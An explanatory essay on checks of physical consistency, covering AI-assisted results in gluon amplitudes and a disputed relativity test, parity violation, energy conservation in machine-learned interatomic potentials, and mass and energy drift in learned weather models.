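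Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found an exception when the momenta align in a special way. They worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and the expression for six had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for the case in which one gluon decays into the others, and then guessed a formula for any number n:

A = the product, for m from 2 to n − 1, of ½[s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2…m)]

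Each s is the sign, +1 or −1, of a certain product of two momenta, and it reverses if the two are swapped. The entry "2…m" stands for the sum of the momenta of gluons 2 to m. Every factor is −1, 0 or 1, so the amplitude is too.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that an internal version of the model then worked for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The physicists spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026).

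The paper lists five conditions that the amplitudes must satisfy. The first four concern the order of the gluons, and the last is a known limit:

- **Cyclic order.** Moving the first gluon to the end of the list leaves the amplitude unchanged.
- **Reflection.** Reversing the list changes the sign if n is odd and changes nothing if n is even.
- **U(1) decoupling.** If one gluon takes every possible place among the others in turn, the amplitudes add up to zero.
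- **Kleiss–Kuijf relations.** Certain other sums over reordered lists must also be zero. One of them, for five gluons, has four terms.
- **Weinberg's soft theorem.** As the energy of one gluon goes to zero, the amplitude must approach a known factor times the amplitude for the remaining n − 1 gluons.

With three gluons, we can do the first two checks by hand. The amplitude is s(1, 2). Because the three momenta sum to zero, s(1, 2), s(2, 3) and s(3, 1) are equal, so rotating the list cyclically leaves the amplitude unchanged. Reversing the list gives s(3, 2), which is −s(2, 3), so the amplitude changes sign, as it should.

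The soft theorem is just as quick to check when the last gluon's energy goes to zero. Conservation of momentum turns the final factor of the formula into ½[s(n−1, n) + s(n, 1)], which is the factor the theorem requires. The remaining factors give the formula for n − 1 gluons.

These conditions differ in how much they test. The formula singles out gluon 1, and Guevara and colleagues used cyclic order to extend it to cases where another gluon plays that role, so cyclic order doesn't test the formula independently. The other three ordering conditions can't show whether the amplitude vanishes, because zero satisfies all of them. The soft theorem can help because physicists already knew that the three-gluon amplitude is not zero, and the theorem then requires the four-gluon amplitude to be nonzero for some momenta.

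The group also confirmed the formula with the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds each amplitude from those with fewer gluons. The recursion is equivalent to adding up every contributing diagram, so this confirmation is more than a plausibility check. Together with the proof, it establishes the result. The quick checks would have been most useful earlier, when the formula was still a guess from four examples.

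Anyone who had checked GPT-5.2's formula against the known rule that these amplitudes vanish would have rejected a correct answer. The check would have seemed safe because the rule was so familiar that physicists built it into their software. Krys, in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, recalls relying on it in code and in hand calculations during a PhD in the field.

The textbook argument for the rule is based on counting vectors. Each gluon has a polarization vector, and a convenient choice of these vectors makes the product of any two of them zero. Each polarization vector must then be multiplied by a momentum for the amplitude to be nonzero. There are n polarization vectors, but a tree diagram has at most n − 2 momenta available, so the amplitude is zero. This choice involves dividing by a quantity that is zero when the momenta align in the special way, so the argument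 fails for those momenta. The alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, and it doesn't occur in real collisions.

Krys concludes that people found this loophole without AI, though OpenAI did not release the transcripts. When Krys asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to examine the textbook argument, the model found the flaw only after a hint. In March, OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reported a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity.

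### The dispute over a test of relativity

In the collision example, it is clear what each check tests. But a new check may test something other than what its inventor intended, and critics say this happened with one that GPT-5 suggested.

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, asked GPT-5 about a paper on quantum mechanics that he had published in 2014. GPT-5 summarized the paper and then proposed a new way to study the same problem, as Hsu describes in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*. The proposal led to Hsu's *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), published in *Physics Letters B*.

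In quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state of a system changes. Normally the Hamiltonian doesn't depend on the state, which makes the theory linear. In 1989 Steven Weinberg explored nonlinear versions in which it depends on the state. Hsu wanted to know whether such theories can be compatible with relativity.

Relativity has no universal "now". Observers who move differently slice spacetime into moments differently, and the predictions must not depend on the slicing. The proposed check takes two points, x and y, that are too far apart for light to travel between them in time. Push the slice forward a little at x and then at y, and note the resulting state. Then do it in the opposite order. The two results must agree, which requires

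[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ[δyN(x) − δxN(y)] = 0

H is the ordinary Hamiltonian at a point, and N is the part that depends on the state. The first bracket is the difference between applying the two operators in one order and in the reverse order. The second part is new. In it, δyN(x) is the change in N at x caused by moving the slice at y.

Hsu applied this condition to three theories. The first is of the type Weinberg proposed, in which N at each point depends on the average value of a field at that point. In the second, N depends on averages over a surrounding region. In the third, a model by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, N depends only on averages at past times and places from which light has had time to reach the point. A referee prompted that test, according to the notes for *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold.

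The second and third theories fail the condition. The first passes if operators at distant points commute, meaning the order in which they act makes no difference. Physicists call this property microcausality. Hsu argues that nonlinear evolution destroys it, and that the first theory therefore fails too.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, ran the missing control. Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, considered ordinary Hamiltonians that don't depend on the state at all, some of them local and some of them linking distant points:

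| Hamiltonian | Depends on the state? | Local? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, local | no | yes | pass |
| Ordinary, linking distant points | no | no | fail |
| Weinberg type | yes | yes | pass, given microcausality |
| Regional averages, or Kaplan–Rajendran | yes | no | fail |

The outcome varies with the third column but not with the second. Oppenheim concludes that the check detects whether a Hamiltonian is local, not whether the theory is nonlinear.

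Oppenheim considers the pass in the third row a serious miss. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown about 35 years earlier that theories of this type allow signals faster than light. Suppose Alice and Bob share two entangled particles whose spins always turn out to be opposite. Before any measurement, Bob's average spin is zero, so the nonlinear part of his Hamiltonian is zero too. If Alice measures her spin and finds it up, Bob's spin is immediately down, however far away he is. His average spin becomes −1, and the nonlinear part is no longer zero. The proposed check includes neither entanglement nor measurement, so it can't detect this.

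Hsu replied in the comments on Oppenheim's blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (superposer, 2025). He pointed out that the Kaplan–Rajendran model fails the check, although its inventors believe it escapes the older argument. "Perhaps that is because the new conditions are more powerful than you think," he wrote. He added that researchers still propose nonlinear theories, so the problem deserves a closer look with the methods of field theory. His reply answers Oppenheim's complaint that the question was settled decades ago, but it doesn't address locality. The Kaplan–Rajendran model depends nonlocally on the state, so its failure is also consistent with Oppenheim's explanation.

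The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri accepts the point about locality but still finds the check useful. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri argues that it exposes nonlocality hidden in the way a Hamiltonian depends on the state, which is otherwise hard to notice. Kajuri also worries about a result by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan, who showed that in more than two dimensions the equation behind the check generally fails to carry a quantum state properly from one arbitrary slice to another. Hsu answered that this problem arises over large changes of slice, and the check uses only tiny ones.

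Hsu's case against the local theory therefore depends on his argument that microcausality breaks down. Kajuri found the argument inconclusive and suspected that it was wrong. Lajos Diósi has since given a short proof that it is wrong. Once we choose a starting state, the average in N is a number that changes with time. The Hamiltonian then acts like any other time-dependent one, so operators that commute at the start continue to commute. Diósi (2026), in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*, works this out for several examples, including a field theory with a local nonlinear term.

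The two critics disagree about whether the local theory should have passed the check. Oppenheim says that the theory breaks the symmetry of relativity and that the check missed it. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, says that the theory obeys the symmetry. In his account, the faster-than-light signals arise only when a measurement on one entangled particle instantly changes the state of the other, which violates causality rather than the symmetry. If Diósi is right, the check's verdict was correct and Hsu was wrong to overrule it. In either case, the check can't exclude local nonlinear theories, although Hsu's paper says it does.

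Hsu had separate copies of AI models generate and verify the steps, and the paper passed peer review, but the flaw remained. When Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper in late 2025, none found the flaw until he pointed it out. Trying a new check on cases with known verdicts, including some that it ought to pass, takes little work. For example, the second row of Oppenheim's table needed only a Hamiltonian with no nonlinearity.

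### When the symmetry or the limit is wrong

Air can cause a false alarm in a symmetry check, as it does in the energy check on a pendulum. If the two colliding bodies move through air, adding a constant velocity to both changes the collision, because it changes their speed relative to the air. A correct program would fail the test unless the tester added the same velocity to the air.

Limits can mislead in a less obvious way when the behavior near a limit differs from the behavior at it. In the 18th century, Jean le Rond d'Alembert proved that a fluid with no viscosity exerts no drag on a body moving through it at a steady speed. But the drag on a sphere moving at a given speed levels off at a substantial value over a wide range of low viscosities, because even a slightly viscous fluid leaves a turbulent wake. A correct formula for the drag on a raindrop would therefore fail a check against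 d'Alembert's result.

A symmetry check can raise a false alarm if the assumed symmetry doesn't hold, as happened in physics with mirror symmetry. Until 1956, nearly all physicists assumed that the mirror image of any physical process is also a possible process. In 1933, Wolfgang Pauli dismissed an equation that Hermann Weyl had proposed in 1929 for a massless particle, because it treats left and right differently. Physicists revived the equation in 1957 to describe the neutrino, which they then thought had no mass.

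By the mid-1950s the assumption was making some experimental data hard to explain. Two particles, called theta and tau, had the same mass and lifetime, which suggested that they were a single particle. But theta decayed into two pions and tau into three, and a single particle could not do both if mirror symmetry held. Theta and tau were in fact the same particle, now called the kaon, so the symmetry check had ruled out the correct explanation.

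In *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions* (1956), Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang examined the evidence for the assumption of mirror symmetry. They found strong evidence for it in electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force, but found that no experiment had tested it for the weak force, which causes these decays and many radioactive ones.

Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues at the U.S. National Bureau of Standards did so within months. They cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, so that a magnetic field could line up the spins of its nuclei, and counted the electrons that came out. More electrons left against the spin than along it. A mirror beside the apparatus would reverse the rotation of the nuclei but not the upward or downward motion of the electrons, so the mirror image would show most electrons leaving along the spin, which never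 happens with real cobalt.

Many physicists then expected a combined symmetry to hold, in which the mirror also exchanges matter and antimatter. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and two colleagues found that the decays of neutral kaons violate this combined symmetry too. The forces between atoms are almost entirely electromagnetic, and the evidence Lee and Yang reviewed for mirror symmetry in electromagnetic interactions still holds. Developers can therefore safely use mirror tests on interatomic potentials, as a later section describes.

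## Testing whether simulated motion conserves energy

The total energy of an isolated system stays constant, so we can check a simulation of one without knowing how the real system would move. Developers now apply this check to neural networks that simulate atoms. Some of these networks don't conserve energy, even though they predict forces about as accurately as networks that do.

### How a simulation moves atoms

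An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy of a set of atoms from their positions. The forces follow from the slope of the energy. If moving an atom slightly to the right would raise the energy, a force pushes it to the left. In molecular dynamics, a program computes the force on every atom, moves all the atoms for a very short time according to Newton's laws, and repeats. A step usually covers one to a few femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a run of 100 picoseconds (10⁻¹⁰ seconds) can take 100,000 steps.

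Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are too slow for long runs or large systems. Neural networks trained on those calculations are nearly as accurate and need several orders of magnitude less computation, according to a review by Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*.

The networks obtain forces in two ways. A conservative model predicts the energy and computes the forces as its slope, which requires a second pass through the network, from output back to input. A direct-force model predicts the forces themselves and skips that pass. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, estimate that computing the slope makes a simulation two to three times slower and training about three times slower. But directly predicted forces are not guaranteed to be the slope of any energy.

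### Work around a closed path

The work that a force does on a moving body is the force along the direction of motion multiplied by the distance. If the force is the slope of an energy, the work between two points depends only on the difference in energy between them. On any path that returns to its starting point, the total work is therefore zero, just as the climbs and descents on a circular hike cancel:

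∮ F · dr = 0

Suppose a body with a mass of 1 moves on a plane, and the force on it at the point (x, y) is

F = (−kx − ay, −ky + ax)

with k = 1 and a = 0.01. The terms with k are an ordinary spring that pulls the body toward the center. The terms with a are an error that pushes it sideways, counterclockwise around the center. At a distance r, the spring's force is kr and the sideways force is ar, so the error is 1% everywhere.

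If the body circles counterclockwise, the sideways force always points along its motion. The work in one turn is the force ar times the circumference 2πr, or 2πar², which is about 0.063 at a radius of 1. The body's speed is 1, so its kinetic energy is ½, and the spring stores another ½. Each turn therefore adds about 6% to the total energy. Because the gain compounds, the energy doubles in 11 turns and grows more than 500-fold in 100. For comparison, an atom in a solid vibrates on the order of a thousand times in 100 picoseconds.

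A clockwise orbit loses energy at the same rate. Almost any other motion combines the two, and its energy eventually rises because one part grows while the other shrinks.

Now suppose the sideways force is absent, but the spring is 1% too stiff (k = 1.01). The force error is again 1% everywhere. The body circles about 0.5% too fast, but its energy doesn't drift. The two models are equally good by average force error, but the energy check rejects only the first, even though the second is also wrong.

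A force error changes the energy only if it acts along the motion. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, measured this for 474 atoms at the boundary between lithium metal and a battery's electrolyte. They started runs from the same positions with the same kinetic energy and changed only the direction of the initial velocities. One direction gave a maximum force error 11.6% larger than the other, but the error did 36.1% less work. A conservation test can't detect this kind of error, because a conservative potential like theirs can assign the system a constant energy while the energy according to quantum calculations changes.

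We can also test forces without following a path. In the example, the x-force changes by −a for each unit of y, and the y-force changes by +a for each unit of x. If the forces were the slope of an energy, these two rates would be equal. Bigi and colleagues turn the mismatch into a score that runs from 0 for fully conservative forces to 1 for forces with no conservative part. The example scores 0.01, which is within the range of 0.004 to 0.032 found for four real direct-force models on a few samples of liquid water.

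### Why the energy must also be smooth

A conservative model can still fail the test, because a simulation moves the atoms in finite steps. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, use a known bound for the Verlet method, the most common way of taking the steps:

|E(T) − E(0)| ≤ C Δt² + C_N Δtᴺ T

Here E(0) and E(T) are the total energies at the start and after time T, and Δt is the step length. N measures the smoothness of the energy function, which must have continuous, bounded derivatives up to about order N. C and C_N depend on neither T nor Δt, and the bound holds for times up to Δt⁻ᴺ.

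The first term allows a small fluctuation that doesn't grow with the length of the run, while the second allows a drift that does. N is small if the energy has kinks but large if the energy is very smooth, in which case a short step makes the drift tiny. C_N grows if the derivatives are large, so an energy that varies sharply over short distances needs shorter steps.

Abrupt jumps in the energy are worse. Many networks create them by considering only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbors, such as 30, to save time. When the 31st atom moves slightly closer than the 30th, the network counts it instead, and the predicted energy jumps. The slope on either side doesn't include the jump, so the atoms don't speed up or slow down to compensate, and the total energy changes.

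Using all neighbors within a fixed distance avoids this swap, but an atom crossing the boundary can still cause a sudden change unless its influence fades smoothly to zero there. Developers make it fade by multiplying the influence by a curve called an envelope function.

Repeating a run with shorter steps helps tell these faults apart. Shorter steps reduce the drift caused by finite steps, but they can't remove the 6% per turn in the example, which the body would gain even if the program followed its motion exactly.

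### Changing one design choice at a time

Fu and colleagues at Meta tested how much each of these choices matters. They trained versions of a small network called eSEN that differed in one respect at a time, then used each to simulate 100 picoseconds of motion in systems unlike its training data. For versions trained on MPTrj, a set of inorganic crystals, they ran 81 simulations, covering 27 metals, each with one atom missing, at three temperatures. For versions trained on small organic molecules, they ran seven simulations of much larger molecules.

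The force errors below are averages on ordinary test data, measured in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per ångström. An ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ meters, roughly the size of an atom.

| Version | Force error, crystals | Force error, organic molecules | Conserves energy in metals? | Conserves energy in large molecules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.0 | 6.4 | yes | yes |
| Direct forces | 43.6 | 11.0 | no | no |
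| At most 30 neighbors | 44.1 | 6.5 | no | no |
| No envelope function | 44.7 | 6.3 | no | no |
| 512 distance curves, not 10 | 48.3 | 5.4 | no | yes |

The direct-force version had a slightly lower force error than the standard one on the crystals, yet energy drifted in its simulations. Its force error was 73% higher on the organic molecules, so ordinary testing would have given some warning there. The neighbor limit and the missing envelope barely affected the force error on either dataset.

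The last row concerns the set of curves the network uses to describe the distance between two atoms. With 512 curves, the network can represent very rapid changes in energy, which improved its accuracy on organic molecules but made it fail on metals.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Design*, found a similar pattern with a different network. One version used a fixed number of neighbors, and another phased neighbors in and out smoothly. Their force errors were almost identical, at 3.01 and 3.02 meV per ångström, but the first had an energy drift of 19 meV per atom and the second 0.7. A third version, which predicted forces directly, had a force error of 4.22 meV per ångström and a drift of 260,000 meV per atom.

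A developer who chooses designs by test error may therefore pick one that can't run a simulation. For example, Lee, Campbell and colleagues (2026) report in *ALIGNN 2.0* that their network predicted material properties more accurately with a fixed number of neighbors, but that the energy jumps made that version unsuitable for molecular dynamics.

Fu and colleagues also found that, among models that passed the energy test, those with lower energy errors on test data tended to predict thermal conductivity and the entropy of a crystal's vibrations more accurately. The relation was weaker when they included models that failed. For example, a direct-force model called eqV2 scored 0.815 at identifying stable materials, close to the 0.831 of the best version of eSEN. But its error score on thermal conductivity was 1.68 against eSEN's 0.34, where 0 is perfect.

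Thermal conductivity depends on how the forces change as atoms move, which an average force error doesn't measure. A limit check like those in the previous section can reveal errors in these changes. To calculate a crystal's vibrations, a program moves an atom slightly and records how the forces change. The result should approach a fixed value as the movement gets smaller. But when Fu and colleagues tested eqV2, reducing the movement from 0.2 to 0.01 ångström increased the average error in the highest vibration frequency almost fivefold.

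A model that fails the energy test can still be accurate enough for some purposes. Limiting the number of neighbors and omitting the envelope greatly increased eSEN's errors in thermal conductivity, but had little effect on its errors in simpler vibrational properties such as heat capacity.

### What direct forces do to simulated water

Bigi and colleagues studied the consequences in liquid water. They trained conservative and direct-force versions of a network called PET, and also tested several general-purpose models. In one experiment, they applied the closed-path condition directly by rotating and deforming one water molecule, with the others held still, and then bringing it back to where it started. The total work was zero, up to rounding, for the conservative models and between −410 and +132 meV for the direct-force models. For comparison, the typical thermal energy at room temperature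 is about 26 meV.

But the error on a single path can be misleading. Orb, a general-purpose direct-force model, had the smallest error on this path, 15 meV, compared with 132 meV for the direct version of PET. In a constant-energy simulation, the water warmed by about 7 degrees per picosecond with the direct version of PET and about ten times faster with Orb. Even at the slower rate, water at room temperature would pass its normal boiling point in about 10 picoseconds. The score based on rates of change ranked the two models correctly, at 0.004 for PET and 0.015 for Orb.

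Many simulations use a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' velocities to keep the temperature near a target and so hides the heating. Bigi and colleagues set the target to 300 kelvin, about room temperature, and measured how far the atoms' temperature was from it. The local thermostat adjusts each atom separately with random kicks, and the global one rescales all the velocities together. The times show how quickly each thermostat acts, so a shorter time means a stronger one.

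| Direct-force model and thermostat | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orb, local, 1,000 femtoseconds | +51 | +60 | +33 |
| Orb, local, 10 femtoseconds | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Orb, global, 10 femtoseconds | +1 | +36 | −70 |
| PET, local, 1,000 femtoseconds | +13 | +11 | +16 |
| PET, local, 10 femtoseconds | +0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| PET, global, 10 femtoseconds | +0.3 | −4 | +10 |

With the global thermostat, the hydrogen atoms in Orb's simulated water were at 336 kelvin and the oxygen atoms at 230, whereas in real water at equilibrium the two have the same temperature. Someone who checked only the overall temperature would miss this fault. Comparing the temperatures of different elements exposes it and takes almost no extra work.

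The strong local thermostat kept both elements close to the target temperature, but its random kicks made the molecules spread through the liquid about five times more slowly. Such a simulation can't give realistic rates of motion. It also needs a longer run to sample the same range of arrangements, which cancels the speed advantage of direct forces.

The group therefore recommends using both kinds of force. A single network can predict both an energy and direct forces. The simulation uses the direct forces at every step and corrects them every eighth step with the slope of the energy. In the group's tests, this took about 20% longer than using direct forces alone, while using conservative forces at every step took more than 90% longer. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative run. Correcting only every sixteenth step saved a little more time, but the temperature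 drifted again.

Direct forces can also speed up training. Bigi and colleagues first trained a network to predict forces directly, then switched to computing them from the slope of the predicted energy. The network matched the accuracy of an ordinary conservative model in about a third of the training time. Fu and colleagues cut training time by 40% in the same way.

*Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) extends the mixed approach by training a direct-force model to match a conservative one. The method periodically applies corrections from the conservative model and can rewind the simulation when the two models occasionally give conflicting results.

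### The case for direct forces

Speed matters in molecular dynamics because the program has to compute the forces at every step. A model that runs twice as fast can simulate twice as much time for the same money. Some tasks don't need a long simulation, so small errors have less time to build up. To find a crystal's stable structure, for example, a program repeatedly moves the atoms in the direction of the forces until the forces nearly vanish.

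Liu, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *MatCalc*, compared two newer Orb models that differ only in how they obtain forces. The models predicted stable structures equally well, had the same error for heat capacity, and were about equally good at predicting the energy released when a compound forms from its elements. But the model that predicts forces directly had about three times the other's error for resistance to compression and six times its error for thermal conductivity.

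Direct forces need not violate conservation, either. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) points out that developers can build conservation into a direct-force model. Bigi and colleagues expect violations to shrink as models become more accurate, since the models learn from conservative forces.

A version of eqV2 trained on a much larger dataset seems to support this. In 10-picosecond runs by Liu, Thakur and colleagues, the energy of silicon changed by only 0.013 meV per atom per picosecond with this model, against 4.5 with the direct version of Orb. But eqV2 was worse at predicting thermal conductivity, typically giving 11% of the reference value, while direct Orb gave 60%.

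The drift test therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order for this property. When the group compared each model's forces with the slope of its own predicted energy, both models were off by about 0.065 electronvolts per ångström. That comparison needs only a few model evaluations, and it revealed a fault in eqV2 that the simulation barely showed.

### Choosing the conditions of the test

A computer can run an energy test automatically, but someone has to choose the conditions, and a poor choice can make a good model fail or a bad one pass.

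The right time step depends on the atoms being simulated. Fu and colleagues used 5 femtoseconds for metals and 1 for organic molecules, the same steps as in the quantum simulations that supplied the structures. If a step works with quantum forces, a model that fails with it probably has a rougher energy surface than the real system. In water, the bond between hydrogen and oxygen vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds, and the Verlet method becomes unstable if the step is longer than that period divided by π, or about 3 femtoseconds. Testing water with the 5-femtosecond step would therefore reject even a model with perfect forces. With a very short step, a model with a rough energy surface might pass.

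The choice of system matters because a model can conserve energy in one material and fail in another, as the version of eSEN with 512 distance curves did. Liu, Qu and colleagues add that constant-energy runs mostly explore atoms near their resting positions, so they rarely test what happens when bonds break. They propose stretching and compressing bonds step by step and looking for sudden changes in the forces. This test took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 40 hours for the simulations whose results it was meant to predict. But it doesn't replace the energy test, because their direct-force model, whose energy drifted enormously, scored better on smoothness than the matching conservative model.

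How much drift is acceptable depends on how long the simulation needs to run. Warming a solid by one degree takes about 0.26 meV per atom. At 4.5 meV per atom per picosecond, the direct version of Orb heats silicon by about 17 degrees per picosecond, which is too much for almost any purpose. The drift of eqV2 amounts to half a degree over 10 picoseconds. At the same rate, it would reach 50 degrees over a nanosecond, a common simulation length.

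Rounding can also cause drift. Liu, Thakur and colleagues ran the conservative version of Orb with numbers stored to about 7 digits and then to about 16. The drift in silicon was 0.13 meV per atom per picosecond with 7 digits and less than 0.0001 with 16. With 7 digits, Orb drifted ten times faster than eqV2, so a tester who compared only those two runs could easily mistake eqV2 for the conservative model. Running the simulation backward gives separate evidence. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) includes both this check and the drift check in a set of fourteen that a later section describes.

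The tester also has to know whether the simulated system is closed. A thermostat adds and removes energy, so the tester has to compare the change in the system's energy with the energy exchanged, instead of checking for a fixed total. The program can record the heat the thermostat adds or removes and subtract it from the change in energy. Any remainder comes from errors in the forces or the time steps. Weather and river models always need this kind of energy budget.

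## Mass and energy budgets in weather and river models

The atmosphere and river basins constantly exchange water and energy with their surroundings, so their total energy can change, unlike that of an isolated group of atoms. We therefore have to check models of them against a budget with a number for every flow in and out.

Suppose that 1,000 millimeters of rain fall on a river basin in a year, 600 evaporate, and the river carries away 400. The amount stored in soil and snow stays the same, and the budget closes. If the rain gauges read 10% too high, the records show an inflow of 1,100 millimeters, and 100 are unaccounted for. It's impossible to tell from the records alone whether the rainfall figure is too high, water is seeping out underground, or the formula for evaporation is wrong.

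A model that has to balance these records makes a different error. If it gets evaporation right, it sends the extra 100 millimeters of recorded rain down the river and predicts a flow of 500 millimeters, which is 25% too high. A model that predicts the correct flow of 400 millimeters fails the check.

How much a gap in the budget means depends on how well we know the flows. If the rain is uncertain by 100 millimeters, the evaporation by 90 and the streamflow by 20, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the budget is √(100² + 90² + 20²), or about 136 millimeters, so a gap of 100 is unremarkable. A budget that closes can also be uninformative. Hydrologists rarely have direct measurements of evaporation for a whole basin, so they often estimate it as rain minus streamflow. The budget then closes however bad the data are, because every error ends up in the evaporation estimate.

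### The missing energy in beta decay

In the 1920s, physicists could not balance the energy budget of beta decay, in which a radioactive nucleus turns into a different nucleus and emits an electron. James Chadwick had found in 1914 that the electrons' energies were spread continuously from near zero to a maximum. Nuclei of the same kind all lose the same amount of energy, so the electrons should all have had the same energy if they carried all of it away.

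One possible explanation was that every electron starts with the maximum energy and loses some of it on the way out of the sample. Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this in 1927 by measuring the heat from a radioactive source in a container that absorbed the electrons and any energy they had lost on the way. If the explanation was right, each decay should have released about a million electronvolts of heat, the maximum electron energy. They measured about 350,000, close to the average electron energy.

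Niels Bohr considered giving up the conservation of energy inside the nucleus, where he saw no firm evidence for it. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in December 1930 that a light, uncharged particle leaves the nucleus with the electron and escapes through the container walls. Both ideas fit the heat measurement, so physicists needed other evidence to choose between them.

The maximum electron energy in beta decay provided some evidence for Pauli's idea that a second, undetected particle carries away the missing energy. If the decay did not conserve energy, there would be no obvious reason for the electron energies to stop at exactly the energy that the nucleus loses. In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott found evidence that they do stop there, as Pauli's idea predicts for decays in which the second particle gets almost no energy. The decay does conserve energy, but the original budget omitted the energy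 carried by this particle, the neutrino, which Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected in 1956.

### Drift in learned weather models

A learned weather model takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state a few hours later, usually six. To forecast ten days ahead, it uses each prediction as the next input. A small gain or loss of water can therefore build up over 40 steps, and most of these models have nothing in their structure to prevent it.

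Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, measured this drift in ten-day forecasts that started on each day of 2020. Their reference was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Developers trained most of the tested models on it. The group tracked three global totals:

- **Dry air mass** is the mass of everything in the atmosphere except water. It stays constant over ten days. The pressure at the surface comes from the weight of the air above, so the group divided it by gravity to get the mass of the air and then subtracted the water vapor.
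- **Water mass** here means the mass of water vapor. Evaporation increases it, and rain and snow reduce it.
- **Total energy** includes heat, gravitational energy, the energy of the wind, and latent heat, which vapor releases when it condenses. Sunlight adds energy, and infrared radiation to space removes it.

The forecast archive lacks evaporation and precipitation for some models, so the group could not calculate a full water budget. Instead, it fitted a straight line to each total. For water and energy, it then subtracted ERA5's trend over the same ten days, so zero drift means that the model's trend matches ERA5's.

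The table gives the average drift in percent per day. HRES is the physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast are purely learned. Google's NeuralGCM combines neural networks with a solver for the equations of air flow.

| Model | Dry air mass | Water mass | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.010 |
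| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.27 | −0.018 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.18 | −0.002 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.02 | +0.003 |

These percentages are easier to judge as amounts. The air above an average square meter of Earth holds about 25 kilograms of vapor, equivalent to 25 millimeters of rain. Pangu-Weather loses about 0.07 millimeters of this a day, or between 2% and 3% of the average daily rainfall. After ten days it has lost nearly 3% of the vapor. The energy drifts look much smaller as percentages because the atmosphere holds so much heat. Pangu-Weather's energy loss is about 5 watts per square meter, compared with the roughly 240 that Earth absorbs from the sun.

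GraphCast's energy drift is small partly because two errors cancel. Its extra vapor adds latent heat at about 1.3 watts per square meter, but total energy falls by about 0.7, so the other forms of energy must be losing about 2. A check of total energy alone would miss most of this, but the water check reveals it.

NeuralGCM's result for dry air is weak evidence about the model. The archive had no surface pressures for NeuralGCM, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used those from ERA5, which determine nearly all of the calculated mass. They acknowledge that this is no longer a strict test of the model's own budget, though they found that the long-term trends didn't depend much on the choice of pressure. The water result is better evidence because it depends mainly on the humidity that NeuralGCM predicted.

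HRES solves physical equations, yet its water mass drifts over five times as fast as NeuralGCM's. The group explains that forecasters tune models like HRES for accuracy over a few days, whereas closed budgets matter most in climate simulations. Water drift is therefore an unreliable way to tell physical models from learned ones.

ERA5 doesn't close its own budgets either. Its producers repeatedly adjust a physical model to fit new observations, and each adjustment can add or remove water and energy. This hardly matters over ten days, since the water drifts changed by less than 0.001 percentage points a day when the group used ECMWF's operational analyses as the reference instead. But over the first 12 hours, the same change raised NeuralGCM's water drift from +0.02% to +0.18% a day, so the result of a short test can depend as much on the reference as on the model.

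### When a forecast is too well balanced

A global total can be correct even when the air and water are in the wrong places. To check their placement, meteorologists can use two approximate balances that link temperature, pressure and wind.

In hydrostatic balance, the decrease of pressure with height supports the weight of the air. Warm air is less dense, so a thicker layer of it is needed to produce the same drop in pressure. The layer in which pressure falls from 850 to 500 hectopascals, roughly 1.5 to 5.5 kilometers above sea level, must thicken by about 16 meters for each degree of warming. A forecast that warms this layer by ten degrees without thickening it violates hydrostatic balance.

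In geostrophic balance, the force that pushes air from high to low pressure cancels the Coriolis force, the sideways deflection caused by Earth's rotation. The wind then blows along lines of equal pressure, faster where the lines are closer together. This balance roughly holds in large weather systems outside the tropics.

Real air departs somewhat from both balances, so the group compared each model's departure with ERA5's. In the table, zero means the two departures are equal on day ten, and a negative number means the forecast is more balanced than the reference. The last two columns show how blurred the forecasts are, measured by the wavelength below which a forecast has lost at least half of the reference's wind energy. FuXi, a learned model from Fudan University, appears here but not in the previous table because its archived forecasts lack humidity.

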